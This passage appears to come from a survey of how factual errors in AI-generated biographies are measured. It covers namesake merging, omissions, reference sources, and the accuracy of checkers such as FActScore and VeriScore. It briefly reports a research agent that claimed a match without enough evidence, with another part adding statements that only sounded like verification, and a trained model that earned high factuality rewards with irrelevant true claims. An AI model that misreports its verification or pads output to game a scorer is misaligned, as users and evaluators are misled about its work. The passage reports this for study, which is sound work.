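Models are now very good at telling namesakes apart when that is the task. In *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026), GPT-5 Nano, a small and cheap model, reached an F1 score of about 95% at deciding whether two records described the same person or organisation. In *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) extracted 38 million facts from GPT-5.1 and used GPT-5-mini to decide which entity each name referred to. They gave every entity an identifier and a short description to keep Munich the city separate from *Munich* the film. In manual checks of entries with identical names, 98 of 100 merges and all 100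 separations were correct. *ProfileFoundry* (2026) tested models on synthetic customer files, asking whether an alert concerned the same customer, and found accuracies of 95% to 100% when the evidence was complete.

Even older models internally distinguish entities that share a name. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) measured how well a model's activations separate such entities. For Llama 2 7B, a smaller relative of the model that merged the two Hanleys, the separation score rose from 0.38 at the input to 0.87 by the eighth layer, as the model processed the surrounding words.

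So the merging in 2023 probably didn't happen simply because models couldn't tell people apart. Writing a biography is a different task, because nobody asks the model whether its passages concern one person or two. Hu and colleagues trace the underlying problem to training on text, which lacks stable identifiers for the things it names. Their pipeline supplies those identifiers from outside.

Even an explicit check for contradictions can fail. *OpenSanctions Pairs* prompts the model to look for contradictions between two records and, if there are none, to treat them as the same entity. This rule is sensible for records with many overlapping fields, but it would merge a record with only the swimmer's birth in 1936 and another with only his namesake's death in 1970, because the two don't contradict each other.

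*DEEPAMBIGQA* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a current model struggling with shared names in a different way. Its questions call for lists, such as the actors in a film called *Heat* who had won an Academy Award, when several films have that title. GPT-5 gave the exact list for 13% of the ambiguous questions and 21% of the unambiguous ones. The answers that models listed were mostly right, typically over 70%, so they failed mainly by leaving answers out. The examples are mostly film titles, and a model that overlooks one of two namesakes can't merge them.

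Lookup tools sometimes return one person's record without showing the model that a namesake exists. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) examined 418 tools that models use to look up records. Among general-purpose tools that limit the number of results, about two in five did not indicate that further records existed. One tool in a popular benchmark returns the first customer whose name and postcode match. A biography system built on such a tool would write about whichever person came first.

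A fairly easy precaution is to check the name before collecting any material. *mimeo* (2026), a system that compiles an expert's public work, runs one web search and uses a model to check whether the name is ambiguous. If it is, the user picks the right person, or the program stops if no user is present. This is better than detecting afterwards that two people were merged, because it also prevents an accurate biography of the wrong person.

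### One error or many

Picking the wrong person is an extreme case of one error causing others. *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (2026) describes a system that writes dossiers on scholars. If it starts from the wrong person's profile page, the mistake carries over to every publication and grant in the dossier.

Smaller errors also lead to others. After a model generates the false claim that Varga was the orchestra's director, it might add a description of her farewell concert in that role and the name of the man who succeeded her. Both details are consistent with the false claim but correspond to nothing real. One way to recognise such *dependent errors* is to correct the earlier mistake and check whether the later details still hold. If "led" becomes "played first violin in", the years 1988 to 1996 are correct, but the successor must be removed.

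Whether to count a false claim and the false details that elaborate on it as one error or several depends on the purpose. Suppose two biographies contain 20 facts each, and one has five unrelated errors while the other has a false career and four false details about it. Both have a FActScore of 75%. The equal scores are fair for readers, because someone who believes everything in either biography ends up with five false beliefs. A developer trying to find out why the model fails would want to know that it made only one initial mistake in the second biography. The distinction also matters when testing a detector, because a hundred false details that come from twenty initial mistakes are weaker evidence about its performance than a hundred unrelated ones.

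Most existing schemes, including FActScore and HalluEntity, count each detail separately. Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) come closer to counting an error once in *KGHaluBench*. They asked 25 models for a short overview of a person or thing, including three specified facts, and first compared each answer with a description of the subject. They gave a zero to any answer that didn't resemble the description, without checking its facts. GPT-5 failed this first test on 8% of the answers it attempted, and about 24% of the facts checked in its remaining answers were wrong or missing. The 8% figure is approximate because the automatic test agreed with human judges only 79% of the time. It also doesn't measure merging, because the prompts gave people's years of birth and death to rule out namesakes.

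A better scheme would label every false detail and record which earlier error it depends on, so that researchers could count all the false details or only the original errors. Neither HalluEntity nor LongFact++ records these links. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) does something similar for AI systems that carry out long searches, by describing the role of each step in a chain. In one example, a system had to find a historian who had given about seven talks on the siege of Leningrad. One part of the system reported a full match without enough evidence, and another adopted the result and added statements that sounded like verification. The labels mark the unsupported report as the start of the problem and the search instruction before it as sound. The historian was in fact the right one, so a chain that starts from an unsupported claim can still end in a true one. An annotator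 tracing errors through a biography would therefore need to label unsupported claims separately from false ones.

### True facts that mislead

Suppose a biography reports that a court convicted Varga of fraud in 1993 but omits that a higher court overturned the verdict a year later. Every name and date is correct, and a reference source would support every atomic fact, yet most readers would conclude that she is a convicted fraudster. FActScore and D-FActScore would both be 100%, because neither measures omissions.

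An omission can't be an error in itself, because a 150-word biography leaves out nearly everything about a life. Robertson and colleagues could count a missing fact as wrong only because their prompt had specifically asked for it. When a prompt asks only for a biography, someone has to decide which omissions matter.

Financial reporting has a rule that could be used for these errors. Annotators for *AuditFraudBench* (2026) read passages from company filings and labelled a passage misleading if it gave investors a distorted impression, even if nothing in it was explicitly false. One ground was omitting material context, as when a company credits customer demand for its growth without mentioning that the growth depended on unusually generous payment terms. The annotators also recorded what made each passage misleading.

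The same rule would fit the fraud conviction, and it resembles the grouping step in D-FActScore, since both depend on what a reader would conclude from the text. The rule would be harder to apply to biographies in general. The annotators of company filings knew what the company had concealed because they had evidence from enforcement cases, but someone checking a biography rarely has a list of what it should include. It would be more practical to check only whether the biography leaves out a later acquittal, correction or withdrawal for each damaging claim. The resulting label would have to apply to the whole passage, because each statement in it is true.

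## When a reference source supports a biographical claim

A true statement can count as an error if the reference source doesn't contain it, and a false one can count as correct if the source repeats it. Min and colleagues accept this openly. They define FActScore relative to a source that its users consider trustworthy, and they list three assumptions behind the score:

- Whether the source supports an atomic fact is beyond debate.
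- Every atomic fact has the same weight.
- The pieces of information in the source do not conflict or overlap.

Min and colleagues thought that biographies and Wikipedia satisfied the other two assumptions reasonably well. Those assumptions are empirical, whereas equal weighting is a scoring choice.

Anyone who reads "not supported" as "false" also assumes that the source contains every true fact a biography might include. FActScore doesn't need this assumption, but many uses of its labels do, such as training a detector of false statements.

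### Disputes over what counts as support

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, wrote explicit rules for people checking claims. Evidence supports a claim if it states or clearly implies every part of the claim, including names, dates and numbers. Evidence contradicts a claim if it conflicts with any part. Otherwise, the checker should answer that the evidence doesn't settle the claim, even if it confirms half of it. Evidence about a different person with the same name neither supports nor contradicts the claim.

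Under these rules, the reference page contradicts the claim that Ilse Varga was born in Graz, because it gives her birthplace as Linz and nobody has two birthplaces. The claim that she directed the Danube Radio Orchestra is less clearly contradicted. According to the page, she played first violin there from 1988 to 1996, and in principle somebody could do both. To count this as a contradiction, an annotator must also assume that a page about her would almost certainly mention eight years as director. Some apparent contradictions therefore rest partly on what the source leaves out.

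Min and colleagues examined facts on which two annotators disagreed. Their percentages fit a sample of 19 facts, which would break down like this:

| Reason for the disagreement | Facts |
| --- | --- |
| The fact has more than one reasonable interpretation | 4 |
| The fact is subjective | 4 |
| Wikipedia makes the fact likely but doesn't state it | 3 |
| The answer depends on how strict the annotator is | 2 |
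| One annotator made a mistake | 4 |
| Wikipedia is inconsistent | 1 |
| Two people have similar names | 1 |

One disputed claim was that Gerhard Fischer was an inventor. The title of his Wikipedia article calls him one, and he patented a metal detector, but Wikipedia also credits Alexander Graham Bell with inventing a metal detector decades earlier.

Annotators disagreed on about 9% of facts, and about 70% of those cases were debatable in this way, so roughly 6% of the facts had no clear label. That hardly matters when a model's FActScore is 58%, but debatable facts could outnumber the errors for a model like gpt-5-thinking, which had an error rate of 3.7% on biographies without browsing.

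### Thirty unsupported facts

Min and colleagues also examined why annotators had marked 30 randomly chosen facts Not-supported. All 30 came from PerplexityAI, the search-based system. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Reason for the label | Facts | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A Wikipedia sentence has a different word, number or date | 10 | The baseball player Eric Hacker was Pitcher of the Year (Wikipedia: Pitcher of the Week) |
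| A Wikipedia sentence conflicts with the fact less directly | 3 | An actress's successful films include one that Wikipedia calls a commercial failure |
| The fact is missing from the page | 7 | The actor Kang Ji-hwan has donated to charities |
| The wording is subjective | 5 | The actor Chadwick Boseman's achievements will prove "heroic" |
| The fact is irrelevant | 1 | Little information is available about Zamfir Arbore |
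| Wikipedia is inconsistent and partly wrong | 1 | The film *Kick* brought Sajid Nadiadwala several awards for a debut director |
| The annotator made a mistake | 3 | Arbore worked for the newspaper *Românul* |

Only 13 of the 30 facts conflict with a particular sentence in Wikipedia. Another seven don't appear there at all. Min and colleagues call these seven "page-level contradictions", reasoning that Wikipedia should have mentioned them if they were true, but the term is misleading because the contradiction is inferred rather than observed.

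Several of the other labels involve little invention. PerplexityAI took the praise of Boseman from a journalist quoted in Wikipedia but dropped the quotation marks. It took the claim about Nadiadwala's awards from an incorrect sentence in Wikipedia, although a Wikipedia table correctly lists a single award. Arbore's job appears in Wikipedia, but on the newspaper's page instead of his own.

With 30 facts, the true share of direct contradictions could plausibly be between about 25% and 63%. The mix probably also differs between systems. PerplexityAI often copied text it had found, so a model writing from memory would probably produce fewer borrowed opinions and more inventions.

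### When silence counts as evidence

The reference page doesn't mention Varga's Halm Prize, but she may still have won it. How much the silence tells a checker depends on two probabilities. Let *p* be the probability that the claim is true before anyone looks at the source, and *m* the probability that the source would mention it if it were true. If the source never mentions false claims, then

P(true, given silence) = *p*(1 − *m*) / [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)]

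Suppose that half of a model's claims about prizes are true. Suppose also that a full article has a 99% chance of mentioning a Nobel Prize its subject won, but only a 30% chance of mentioning a regional music prize. If the article doesn't mention the prize, a Nobel claim has only about a 1% chance of being true, so it is safe to label it false. A claim about the music prize still has a 41% chance of being true, so labeling it false would often be a mistake.

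Both situations occur among the seven missing facts. PerplexityAI listed *Cleopatra* (1934) among the notable films of the actress Julia Faye, but her Wikipedia page doesn't mention the film and the film's page doesn't mention her. A notable role should appear on at least one of them, so its absence from both is fairly good evidence against the claim. The absence of Kang Ji-hwan's donations is weaker evidence, because many actors give to charity without their Wikipedia pages recording it.

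Min and colleagues tested how often claims that Wikipedia doesn't support are true. They took 30 such claims from ChatGPT's biographies of rare and very rare subjects, searched the web for them, and found that three were true. One was that Hibo Wardere had published a memoir, which Google Books lists but Wikipedia didn't mention. They concluded that Wikipedia covers most of the important information about people.

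That conclusion is reasonable for ChatGPT in 2023, although a sample of 30 is also compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 27%. For the rarest subjects, Wikipedia supported only 16% of ChatGPT's facts. If a tenth of the remaining 84% were true, the share of true facts would be about 24%, or about one and a half times the score.

The result doesn't carry over to better models, because *p* changes. If 90% of a model's claims about minor prizes are true and *m* is still 30%, a claim that the source doesn't mention has an 86% chance of being true, so the same label would usually be wrong.

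Silence also affects comparisons between models. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a test of small language models on 500 subjects of Wikipedia articles, not all of them people. A larger model split each answer into facts and labelled them supported (S), contradicted (C) or inconclusive (I) against the article. Between 44% and 73% of facts were inconclusive, depending on the model. Two of the models tested come out in a different order depending on how the score treats those facts:

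| | Qwen3-0.6B | Phi-4-mini-instruct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supported | 31.1% | 27.3% |
| Contradicted | 16.3% | 8.0% |
| Inconclusive | 52.6% | 64.7% |
| Score that counts inconclusive facts as errors, S/(S+C+I), averaged over subjects | 31.6% | 29.5% |
| Score that leaves them out, S/(S+C) | 65.7% | 77.4% |

Qwen is slightly ahead if inconclusive facts count as errors, and Phi is well ahead if they are left out. Counting them penalises a model for true but obscure details, while leaving them out means that fabricated details go unpenalised if Wikipedia wouldn't cover them. Publishing all three shares, as *It's All Training* does, at least lets readers see how much of a model's lead comes from this choice.

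### Wikipedia compared with web search

A larger source should contain relevant information for more claims. Amatya and colleagues measured the effect of source size in a study of five published methods for training models to be more factual. They applied each method to the same small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and asked the resulting models and the original for 495 biographies. VeriScore, an automatic tool, extracted the checkable claims and compared each with ten web search results. The researchers then repeated the comparison with the same judge model, using only the subject's article in a 2023 copy of English Wikipedia.

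Precision, the share of claims that the source supports, fell by about twenty points for every model that wrote at length. These are the averages for the original model, which made 27.6 claims per biography:

| Source | Supported claims per biography | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Web search | 12.0 | 35.1% |
| The subject's Wikipedia article | 5.5 | 14.0% |

The Wikipedia articles supported only two fifths of the claims that web search supported, while web search supported nearly all the claims that the articles did. The published agreement rate implies that a typical biography contained about seven claims supported only by the web and about half a claim supported only by Wikipedia.

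The choice of source affected the scores more than the choice of training method did, and it also changed the ranking. Models trained with two of the methods, FLAME and FactGRPO, scored slightly below the original model when VeriScore used the web and above it when the judge used Wikipedia. For FactGRPO, the gain with Wikipedia was statistically significant. A developer could conclude that this training worked or that it achieved nothing, depending only on the source.

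The gap could have several causes. The most obvious is that the articles are thin, but the software, which searched each article by keyword in windows of 25 words, may also have missed relevant passages. Some of the web pages may have been wrong, or newer than the copy of Wikipedia. The study doesn't separate these causes, so it doesn't show that the missing three fifths are all true facts that Wikipedia omits.

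### Errors in the checking itself

VeriScore also gave credit for claims that were not about the subject. When asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, a model trained with FactGRPO wrote that it had no information about him and then explained that garden designers consider the climate and the soil. Evidence for such statements is easy to find, so the answer got a factuality reward of 0.93 out of 1. When asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, the same model wrote about the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa instead, and the answer got 0.67.

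Between 36% and 46% of each model's biographies contained at least one true but irrelevant claim, excluding the one method that produced one-sentence answers. Removing such claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points. FActScore's human annotators could label these claims Irrelevant, but VeriScore has no equivalent label. VeriScore also counted near-duplicate claims separately, so one biography got credit twice for saying that a woman was a community leader.

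When Amatya and colleagues ran the scoring twice on the same answers, the two runs produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. A claim can therefore appear or disappear without any change in the text or the evidence.

VeriScore results can also change with the set of models being compared, because the metric rewards detail as well as precision. Recall is min(1, *S*/*K*), where *S* is the number of supported claims and *K* is a target, usually the median number of claims among those models. The final score, F1@K, combines this recall with precision. In one scoring pass, the same biographies from the original model scored 0.44 with a *K* of 5 and 0.33 with a *K* of 29.

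To find out how often VeriScore's verdicts were right, two of the researchers independently checked 300 claims, 200 from biographies and 100 from answers to other factual prompts. They had to judge each claim from the search results alone, without seeing VeriScore's verdicts or using their own knowledge. Both thought 24 of the 300 weren't claims at all. On the rest, they agreed 78% of the time about whether the search results supported the claim, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.50.

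Where the two agreed, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. (A claim that the evidence didn't settle counted as unsupported, as it does for VeriScore.) The search results therefore supported about a third of the claims that VeriScore had rejected. Amatya and colleagues conclude that VeriScore's precision scores are, if anything, too low.

If the same rates held for all of the original model's claims, its corrected precision against the web would be 0.35 × 0.97 + 0.65 × 0.35, or about 57% instead of 35%. Wikipedia verdicts were correct for 76% of accepted claims and 78% of rejected ones, which would raise precision from 14% to about 30%. These corrections are crude, because the audit left out claims on which the two checkers disagreed and deliberately included many irrelevant ones. Still, they suggest that the gap between the sources is real, and that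 the checker's mistakes can shift a score by about as much as changing the source.

The 97% is the share of claims accepted by VeriScore that the search results actually supported. The audit didn't address whether the search results themselves were true.

### Contradictions within Wikipedia

FActScore assumes that its reference source doesn't contradict itself, which is nearly true of Wikipedia. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) drew 700 atomic facts at random from English Wikipedia and used a system called CLAIRE to search the rest of the encyclopedia for conflicting statements. CLAIRE flagged 44 facts, and people confirmed that 23 of them, or 3.3% of the sample, conflicted with another statement in Wikipedia. The 99% confidence interval is 1.6% to 5.0%. The estimate is a lower bound because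 CLAIRE may have missed some conflicts.

When two statements conflict, at least one is wrong. If half of the conflicting facts are wrong, about 1.6% of Wikipedia's facts are false, counting only these conflicts. That is negligible when measuring a model that gets 40% of its facts wrong, but it is more than the 1.0% error rate that OpenAI measured for gpt-5-thinking with browsing, so Wikipedia alone could not reliably confirm a rate that low.

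Many of the conflicts involve details common in biographies. Semnani and colleagues collected 331 conflicting facts from important articles. More than half were numerical discrepancies, and 23% of the total were off by exactly one, often in a date or year. For example, the article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer gives Lúcio Costa's age in 1936 as 29, but Costa's own article puts his birth in February 1902, which would make him 34 for most of that year.

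A checker that reads only Costa's article would reject the claim that he was 29 in 1936. One that searches all of Wikipedia might find the Niemeyer article first and accept it. Using only the subject's own page avoids many such conflicts, but it misses facts like Arbore's job, which appears only on the newspaper's page. Semnani and colleagues found that in FEVEROUS, a collection of claims for testing fact-checkers, 7.3% of the claims labelled as supported could have received the opposite label if the annotator had used a different Wikipedia article.

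Some apparent contradictions arise because two people share a name. One article gives Jonathan Browning's birth year as 1859, and another gives 1805. Both are right, because the articles are about a son and his father. All the automatic systems in the study often confused people with the same name, and the best had an AUROC of only 0.75 at detecting real contradictions. These systems used models from 2024 and early 2025, and systems using current models may well do better.

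### Thin articles and other languages

How likely Wikipedia is to mention a true fact about someone depends on who the person is and which language the checker reads. *Cross-lingual Biography Enrichment via Claim Extraction and Alignment* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) paired the English biographies of 300 women from non-English-speaking backgrounds with their biographies in French, Chinese or Azerbaijani. Software extracted and compared the claims in each pair. The English articles averaged 31 claims and the others 89.

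| Relation of the non-English claims to the English article | Share |
| --- | --- |
| The English article already covers the claim | 13.9% |
| The claim adds detail to something in the English article | 26.2% |
| The claim conflicts with the English article | 11.4% |
| The English article has nothing corresponding | 48.6% |

If a model restated one of these longer articles perfectly in English, a checker using English Wikipedia would fully confirm only about 14% of its claims. Most of the others would count as unsupported, and about one in nine would appear to be contradicted.

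This is close to a worst case, because Song and colleagues chose women whose non-English articles were richer. They did not study men, so their figures can't separate the effects of gender and country on the gap. They cite earlier work by Angela Fan and Claire Gardent, who found that a shortage of web evidence made women's biographies harder to generate. The 11.4% is also uncertain, since it comes from an automatic classifier and includes cases where one article is merely older than the other.

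Factual differences between language editions are normal in Wikipedia. *Factual Inconsistencies in Multilingual Wikipedia Tables* (2025) explains that editors compile each edition independently instead of translating a common text. In its opening example, which is not biographical, the Chinese, Italian and German articles on the Seven Summits, a set of seven mountains, give different death rates for climbers.

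For a biography of a French politician, it would make sense to check the French Wikipedia article as well as the English one. This would leave fewer claims unmentioned but introduce more conflicts, which would require a rule for resolving them. Using only English Wikipedia biases error rates against people whose lives other editions describe better.

### Facts that change

A person's job, marital status and number of published books can change, unlike their birthplace. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) selected the questions whose answers change over time from five popular question sets released between 2017 and 2023. They then compared the stored answers with current ones. By July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the stored answers to these questions were out of date.

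The outdated answers caused some correct responses to be marked wrong. Across eight models, between 8% and 24% of the responses to these questions matched the current facts but not the stored answer. GPT-4o mini had the highest rate on four of the five sets. These figures are somewhat uncertain because the lookup system was right only about 90% of the time in a manual check. The questions also covered general topics, and this problem would hardly affect a biography of someone long dead.

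A fixed copy of Wikipedia can be out of date about living people. Min and colleagues used a copy from April 2023, and Amatya and colleagues also used one from 2023. If a subject took a new post in 2025 and a current model reports it correctly, neither copy would support the claim. However, a fixed copy lets other researchers repeat the measurement exactly, which they can't do with live search results. One compromise is to keep the fixed copy but exclude claims about anything after its date.

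Outdated text can also mislead the model that writes the answer. BoolQ, one of the question sets, includes a passage with each question. Without the passages, the small model Qwen2.5-7B matched the current facts 2.7 percentage points more often than the stored answers, but with them it matched the stored answers 12.2 points more often. A search-based system that writes a biography from an old page could make the same kind of error, and a checker that retrieves the same page would find full support for it.

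### Web pages that repeat model output

Web search supports more claims than Wikipedia does, but some of the pages it returns were written by language models. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) audited the sources that AI search engines cite in answers about politics, health and the environment, and found AI-generated content in about 16% of them. The audit didn't cover biographies, and AI-generated text isn't necessarily false.

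The danger is circular support. Suppose a model invents the Halm Prize for Varga, a content site publishes the biography, and a search engine indexes it. A checker who searches for "Ilse Varga Halm Prize" then finds a page that states the claim word for word. Under the rules that Amatya and colleagues used, the checker would be correct to mark the claim as supported. Obscure subjects are probably the most exposed, since there are fewer genuine pages to fill the top results.

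Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, argue that this could happen to search as a whole. They describe a process in which AI-generated pages first dominate the results and reduce the variety of sources, and then low-quality or deliberately misleading pages get through as well. In their experiments with deliberately harmful pages, a standard keyword method let through about 19% of the harmful content, while ranking methods based on language models suppressed more of it.

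Neither study measured how often a false claim about a person finds support in this way. Researchers could test this by tracing supported claims to pages that predate language models, or by requiring two sources with separate origins. Counting pages isn't enough, because ten sites can copy one biography.

### The subject as judge

A judge who already knows the answers avoids most of these problems. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus judges biographies of himself. He reasoned that a researcher who isn't widely known represents ordinary people better than a celebrity does, and he knows of no namesakes who could confuse the results.

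For most claims, this design removes the unmentioned category. Monperrus knows that he received his doctorate in 2008, so he could reject 2007 and 2009 without searching for a source. He could also reject errors that a web search might well have supported. One model credited him with RepairThemAll, software that his former students wrote without him, so his name probably appears near it on many pages. Three models attributed to him a European Research Council grant that he never had.

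He also tested language models as judges, giving each one his list of known falsehoods. Gemini 3 Pro did best, with an F1 score of 0.93. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.81, GPT-5.2 scored 0.74 and GPT-4o mini scored 0.29.

The list makes fact-checking much easier because the judge only has to recognise a known falsehood in different words, so an F1 of 0.93 doesn't show that it could check facts as reliably without the list. Gemini 3 Pro's own biography of Monperrus contained four false statements, which suggests that it succeeded as a judge because of the list, not because it knew his life. As he points out, a judge of this kind can't detect a new falsehood, so it would undercount the errors of any model that invents one.

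The benchmark also covers only one person and one answer per model, and no second annotator checked the work. Some of its figures are inconsistent. The text says that he evaluated 29 models, but the full results list 33, and GPT-4 has eight errors in one place and seven in another. The subject of a biography may also misremember events or prefer a flattering version of them, and he has no special authority over subjective claims, such as how influential his work has been.

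More seriously, the method can't cover dead people, and each new subject has to check every answer personally. Monperrus suggests extending it to other researchers, which would at least show whether his results are typical. The benchmark may also become less reliable over time. His paper prints many of the false statements next to the correct facts, so models trained on it could write better biographies of him without getting better at writing about anyone else.

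## Automatic checking against sources

Min and colleagues wrote software to score 6,500 biographies because human fact-checkers would have cost $26,000. Most later checkers work in a similar way.

### The pipeline, step by step

For the sentence about Ilse Varga, a typical checker works like this:

1. Split the text. A language model rewrites the sentence as short claims, such as "She was born in Graz" and "She won the Halm Prize".
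2. Make each claim stand alone. "She won the Halm Prize" becomes "Ilse Varga won the Halm Prize".
3. Retrieve evidence. A search program looks for passages about each claim in Wikipedia or on the web.
4. Judge. A language model reads the claim and the passages and decides whether they support it.
5. Aggregate. The software calculates the share of supported claims, which is 20% if the sentence yields five claims.

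The second and third steps are particularly difficult with biographies. Suppose the text continues: "She studied with Emil Roth, whose father founded the orchestra. He won the Halm Prize in 1962." If "he" means Emil but the software substitutes the father's name, it will check a claim that isn't in the biography.

FActScore's software skips the second step. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) point out in *VERISCORE* that the software extracted "His notable film credits include The Game" from a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty without saying who "he" was. This does little harm when the claim is about the biography's subject, because the software searches only that person's Wikipedia page. But it would look for Emil Roth's prize on Varga's page and probably reject a true claim.

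Searching a single page avoids evidence about other people with the same name, provided the page is about the right person. A web search for "Ilse Varga was born in Graz" could return a page about another Ilse Varga who was born there, and the judge would then accept the false birthplace. D-FActScore avoids this by deciding which person a claim is about before checking it.

Retrieval also causes most of the mistakes made when the checker has the right page. Min and colleagues examined 30 wrong verdicts from their most accurate judge. In 21 of them, the retrieved passages contained no direct evidence for or against the claim. In five, other passages distracted the judge, and in one, it misread the right passage. Some claims can't be checked against only a few passages. To reject the claim that an actor appeared in a certain film, a checker may have to read the whole page and find no mention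 of the film.

### FActScore's estimator

Min and colleagues tested two judges, ChatGPT and a small version of Meta's LLaMA trained to follow instructions, with several methods:

- With no retrieval, the judge sees only the claim and the question "True or False?".
- With retrieval, it also sees five passages from the subject's page, each up to 256 tokens long.
- A token-likelihood test hides each token of the claim in turn, and a separate model estimates from the reference text how likely that token is. The software averages these likelihoods and accepts the claim if the average is high enough.
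- The combined method accepts a claim only if both the judge with retrieval and the likelihood test accept it.

The table shows the FActScores that each method produced for biographies from three systems, with the distance from the human score in brackets.

| Judge and method | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human annotators | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
| Random verdicts | 50.0 (7.5) | 50.0 (8.3) | 50.0 (21.5) |
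| LLaMA, no retrieval | 49.6 (7.1) | 50.5 (7.8) | 36.8 (34.7) |
| LLaMA, retrieval | 56.6 (14.1) | 75.4 (17.1) | 71.6 (0.1) |
| Likelihood test alone | 57.3 (14.8) | 72.0 (13.7) | 72.9 (1.4) |
| LLaMA, combined | 41.1 (1.4) | 58.7 (0.4) | 61.6 (9.9) |
| ChatGPT, no retrieval | 82.1 (39.6) | 90.1 (31.7) | 74.8 (3.3) |
| ChatGPT, retrieval | 47.6 (5.1) | 65.1 (6.8) | 72.3 (0.8) |
| ChatGPT, combined | 37.3 (5.2) | 53.6 (4.7) | 62.8 (8.7) |

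Min and colleagues report an error rate below 2%. For each of the three systems they tested, at least one method achieves this, but no method does so for all three. Someone scoring a new model has no human score to show which method to use. Min and colleagues recommend running two methods, LLaMA combined and ChatGPT with retrieval, which both rank the three systems correctly, and reporting how well their results correlate.

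The likelihood test helps LLaMA because what a name suggests can sway a judge. Even with retrieval, LLaMA accepted the false claim that Samuel Oboh is Nigerian. The likelihood test rejected it, using a passage that calls him a Canadian architect. ChatGPT was less prone to this error, and adding the test made its individual verdicts slightly worse.

### How a good average can hide bad verdicts

Suppose a set of biographies contains 100 facts and the source supports 60 of them. A checker that wrongly accepts 10 unsupported facts and wrongly rejects 10 supported ones still reports the correct figure of 60% supported, although 20 of its verdicts are wrong and a quarter of the facts it rejects are supported. A second checker that wrongly accepts five unsupported facts and makes no other mistakes reports 65%, so it looks worse on the average even though it makes a quarter as many errors.

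In general, the error in the score is the difference between two kinds of mistake:

error in score = (wrongly accepted − wrongly rejected) / all facts

The share of wrong verdicts depends on the sum of two errors, false claims marked as supported and true claims marked as unsupported. These errors can cancel out in the average, so a checker's overall score can be close to the human score even when many of its verdicts are wrong. For InstructGPT's biographies, random verdicts came within 7.5 points of the human score, closer than LLaMA with retrieval, because the human score happened to be near 50%.

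Min and colleagues also measured how well each method finds unsupported facts, using F1. Combining F1 with the scores above gives a rough count of the mistakes on ChatGPT's biographies:

| | LLaMA, combined | ChatGPT, retrieval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance from the human FActScore | 0.4 points | 6.8 points |
| F1 for unsupported facts | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Wrongly accepted, per 100 facts | about 12 | about 11 |
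| Wrongly rejected, per 100 facts | about 12 | about 4 |
| Wrong verdicts, per 100 facts | about 24 | about 15 |

The method with the nearly perfect average got about one verdict in four wrong. It would be the better choice for ranking models, but a worse one for marking errors in a biography.

An automatic score can be close to the human one on average but far off for a single biography. In *FactReasoner*, Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025) ran FActScore's prompt with Llama 3.1 70B, a much stronger open model, on 157 labelled ChatGPT biographies. The average score was 59%, against 62% by the human labels, but the score for an individual biography differed from its human-labelled score by 16 points on average.

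### What later checkers changed

SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaced Wikipedia with Google Search and added two steps after splitting the text into claims. One rewrites vague references, and the other drops claims it classifies as irrelevant. Song and colleagues found that the relevance step sometimes removed claims worth checking. They also reported that the fixed prompt text for the two steps cost about $1.70 per 100 claims with GPT-4. Processing 100 claims one after another took them 35 minutes, and at that rate a biography with 35 claims would take about 12 minutes.

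Song and colleagues' own tool, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims, which they define as descriptions of a single event or state with the details needed to identify it. VeriScore gives the model up to three sentences before the current one and one after it, so that it can resolve pronouns without a separate step. Three raters compared the resulting lists with SAFE's for texts of many kinds, and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgements. The comparison was somewhat unfair to SAFE because Song and colleagues left out its relevance step to save money. That step is meant to remove some of the claims the raters disliked, such as "3.2 is a number".

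In the VeriScore study, people compared 320 claims from various kinds of text with search results and found 176 supported, 9 contradicted and 135 inconclusive. The search results therefore contradicted only about 6% of the claims they did not support. VeriScore labels both contradicted and inconclusive claims "unsupported", so that label is weak evidence that a claim is false. Where three people labelled the same 50 claims, all three agreed on 82%.

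Checking 400 GPT-4o answers with commercial models cost $1,038, or about $2.60 each. The answers averaged 40 sentences, so at the same rate per sentence an eight-sentence biography would cost about 50 cents, and probably more because biographies pack many claims into each sentence. Song and colleagues also trained small open models to extract claims and judge them. The open judge's F1 was 0.84 against the human labels, but extracting claims from the 400 answers took about four hours on one graphics processor. *VeriFastScore* (2025) presents a faster method based on VeriScore, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore as its main metric, running it with GPT-5.

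A newer checker isn't automatically better on biographies. In the tests by Marinescu and colleagues, VeriScore's prompt accepted only 38% of facts, far below the 62% that people had accepted, and its individual verdicts were less accurate than those from FActScore's simpler prompt. (They used Wikipedia passages, whereas Song and colleagues designed VeriScore for web search.)

Marinescu and colleagues' FactReasoner estimates the probability that each passage supports or contradicts a claim, then combines the estimates into a probability that the claim is true. If one passage supports a claim with probability 0.8 and another contradicts it with probability 0.9, the claim has a 32% chance of being true. The full method had an F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.73 for FActScore's prompt with the same Llama model, and reduced the average error per biography from 16 points to 11.

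FactReasoner's gain came from comparing each claim with the passages retrieved for every other claim in the biography, and doesn't seem to be due to its probability calculation. When it used only the passages retrieved for the claim itself, its F1 was 0.71, slightly below FActScore's. This fits the finding that most wrong verdicts stem from missing evidence. However, the method takes much more computation, since 31 claims with three passages each can require almost 2,900 comparisons instead of 31 judgements.

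#### Open models

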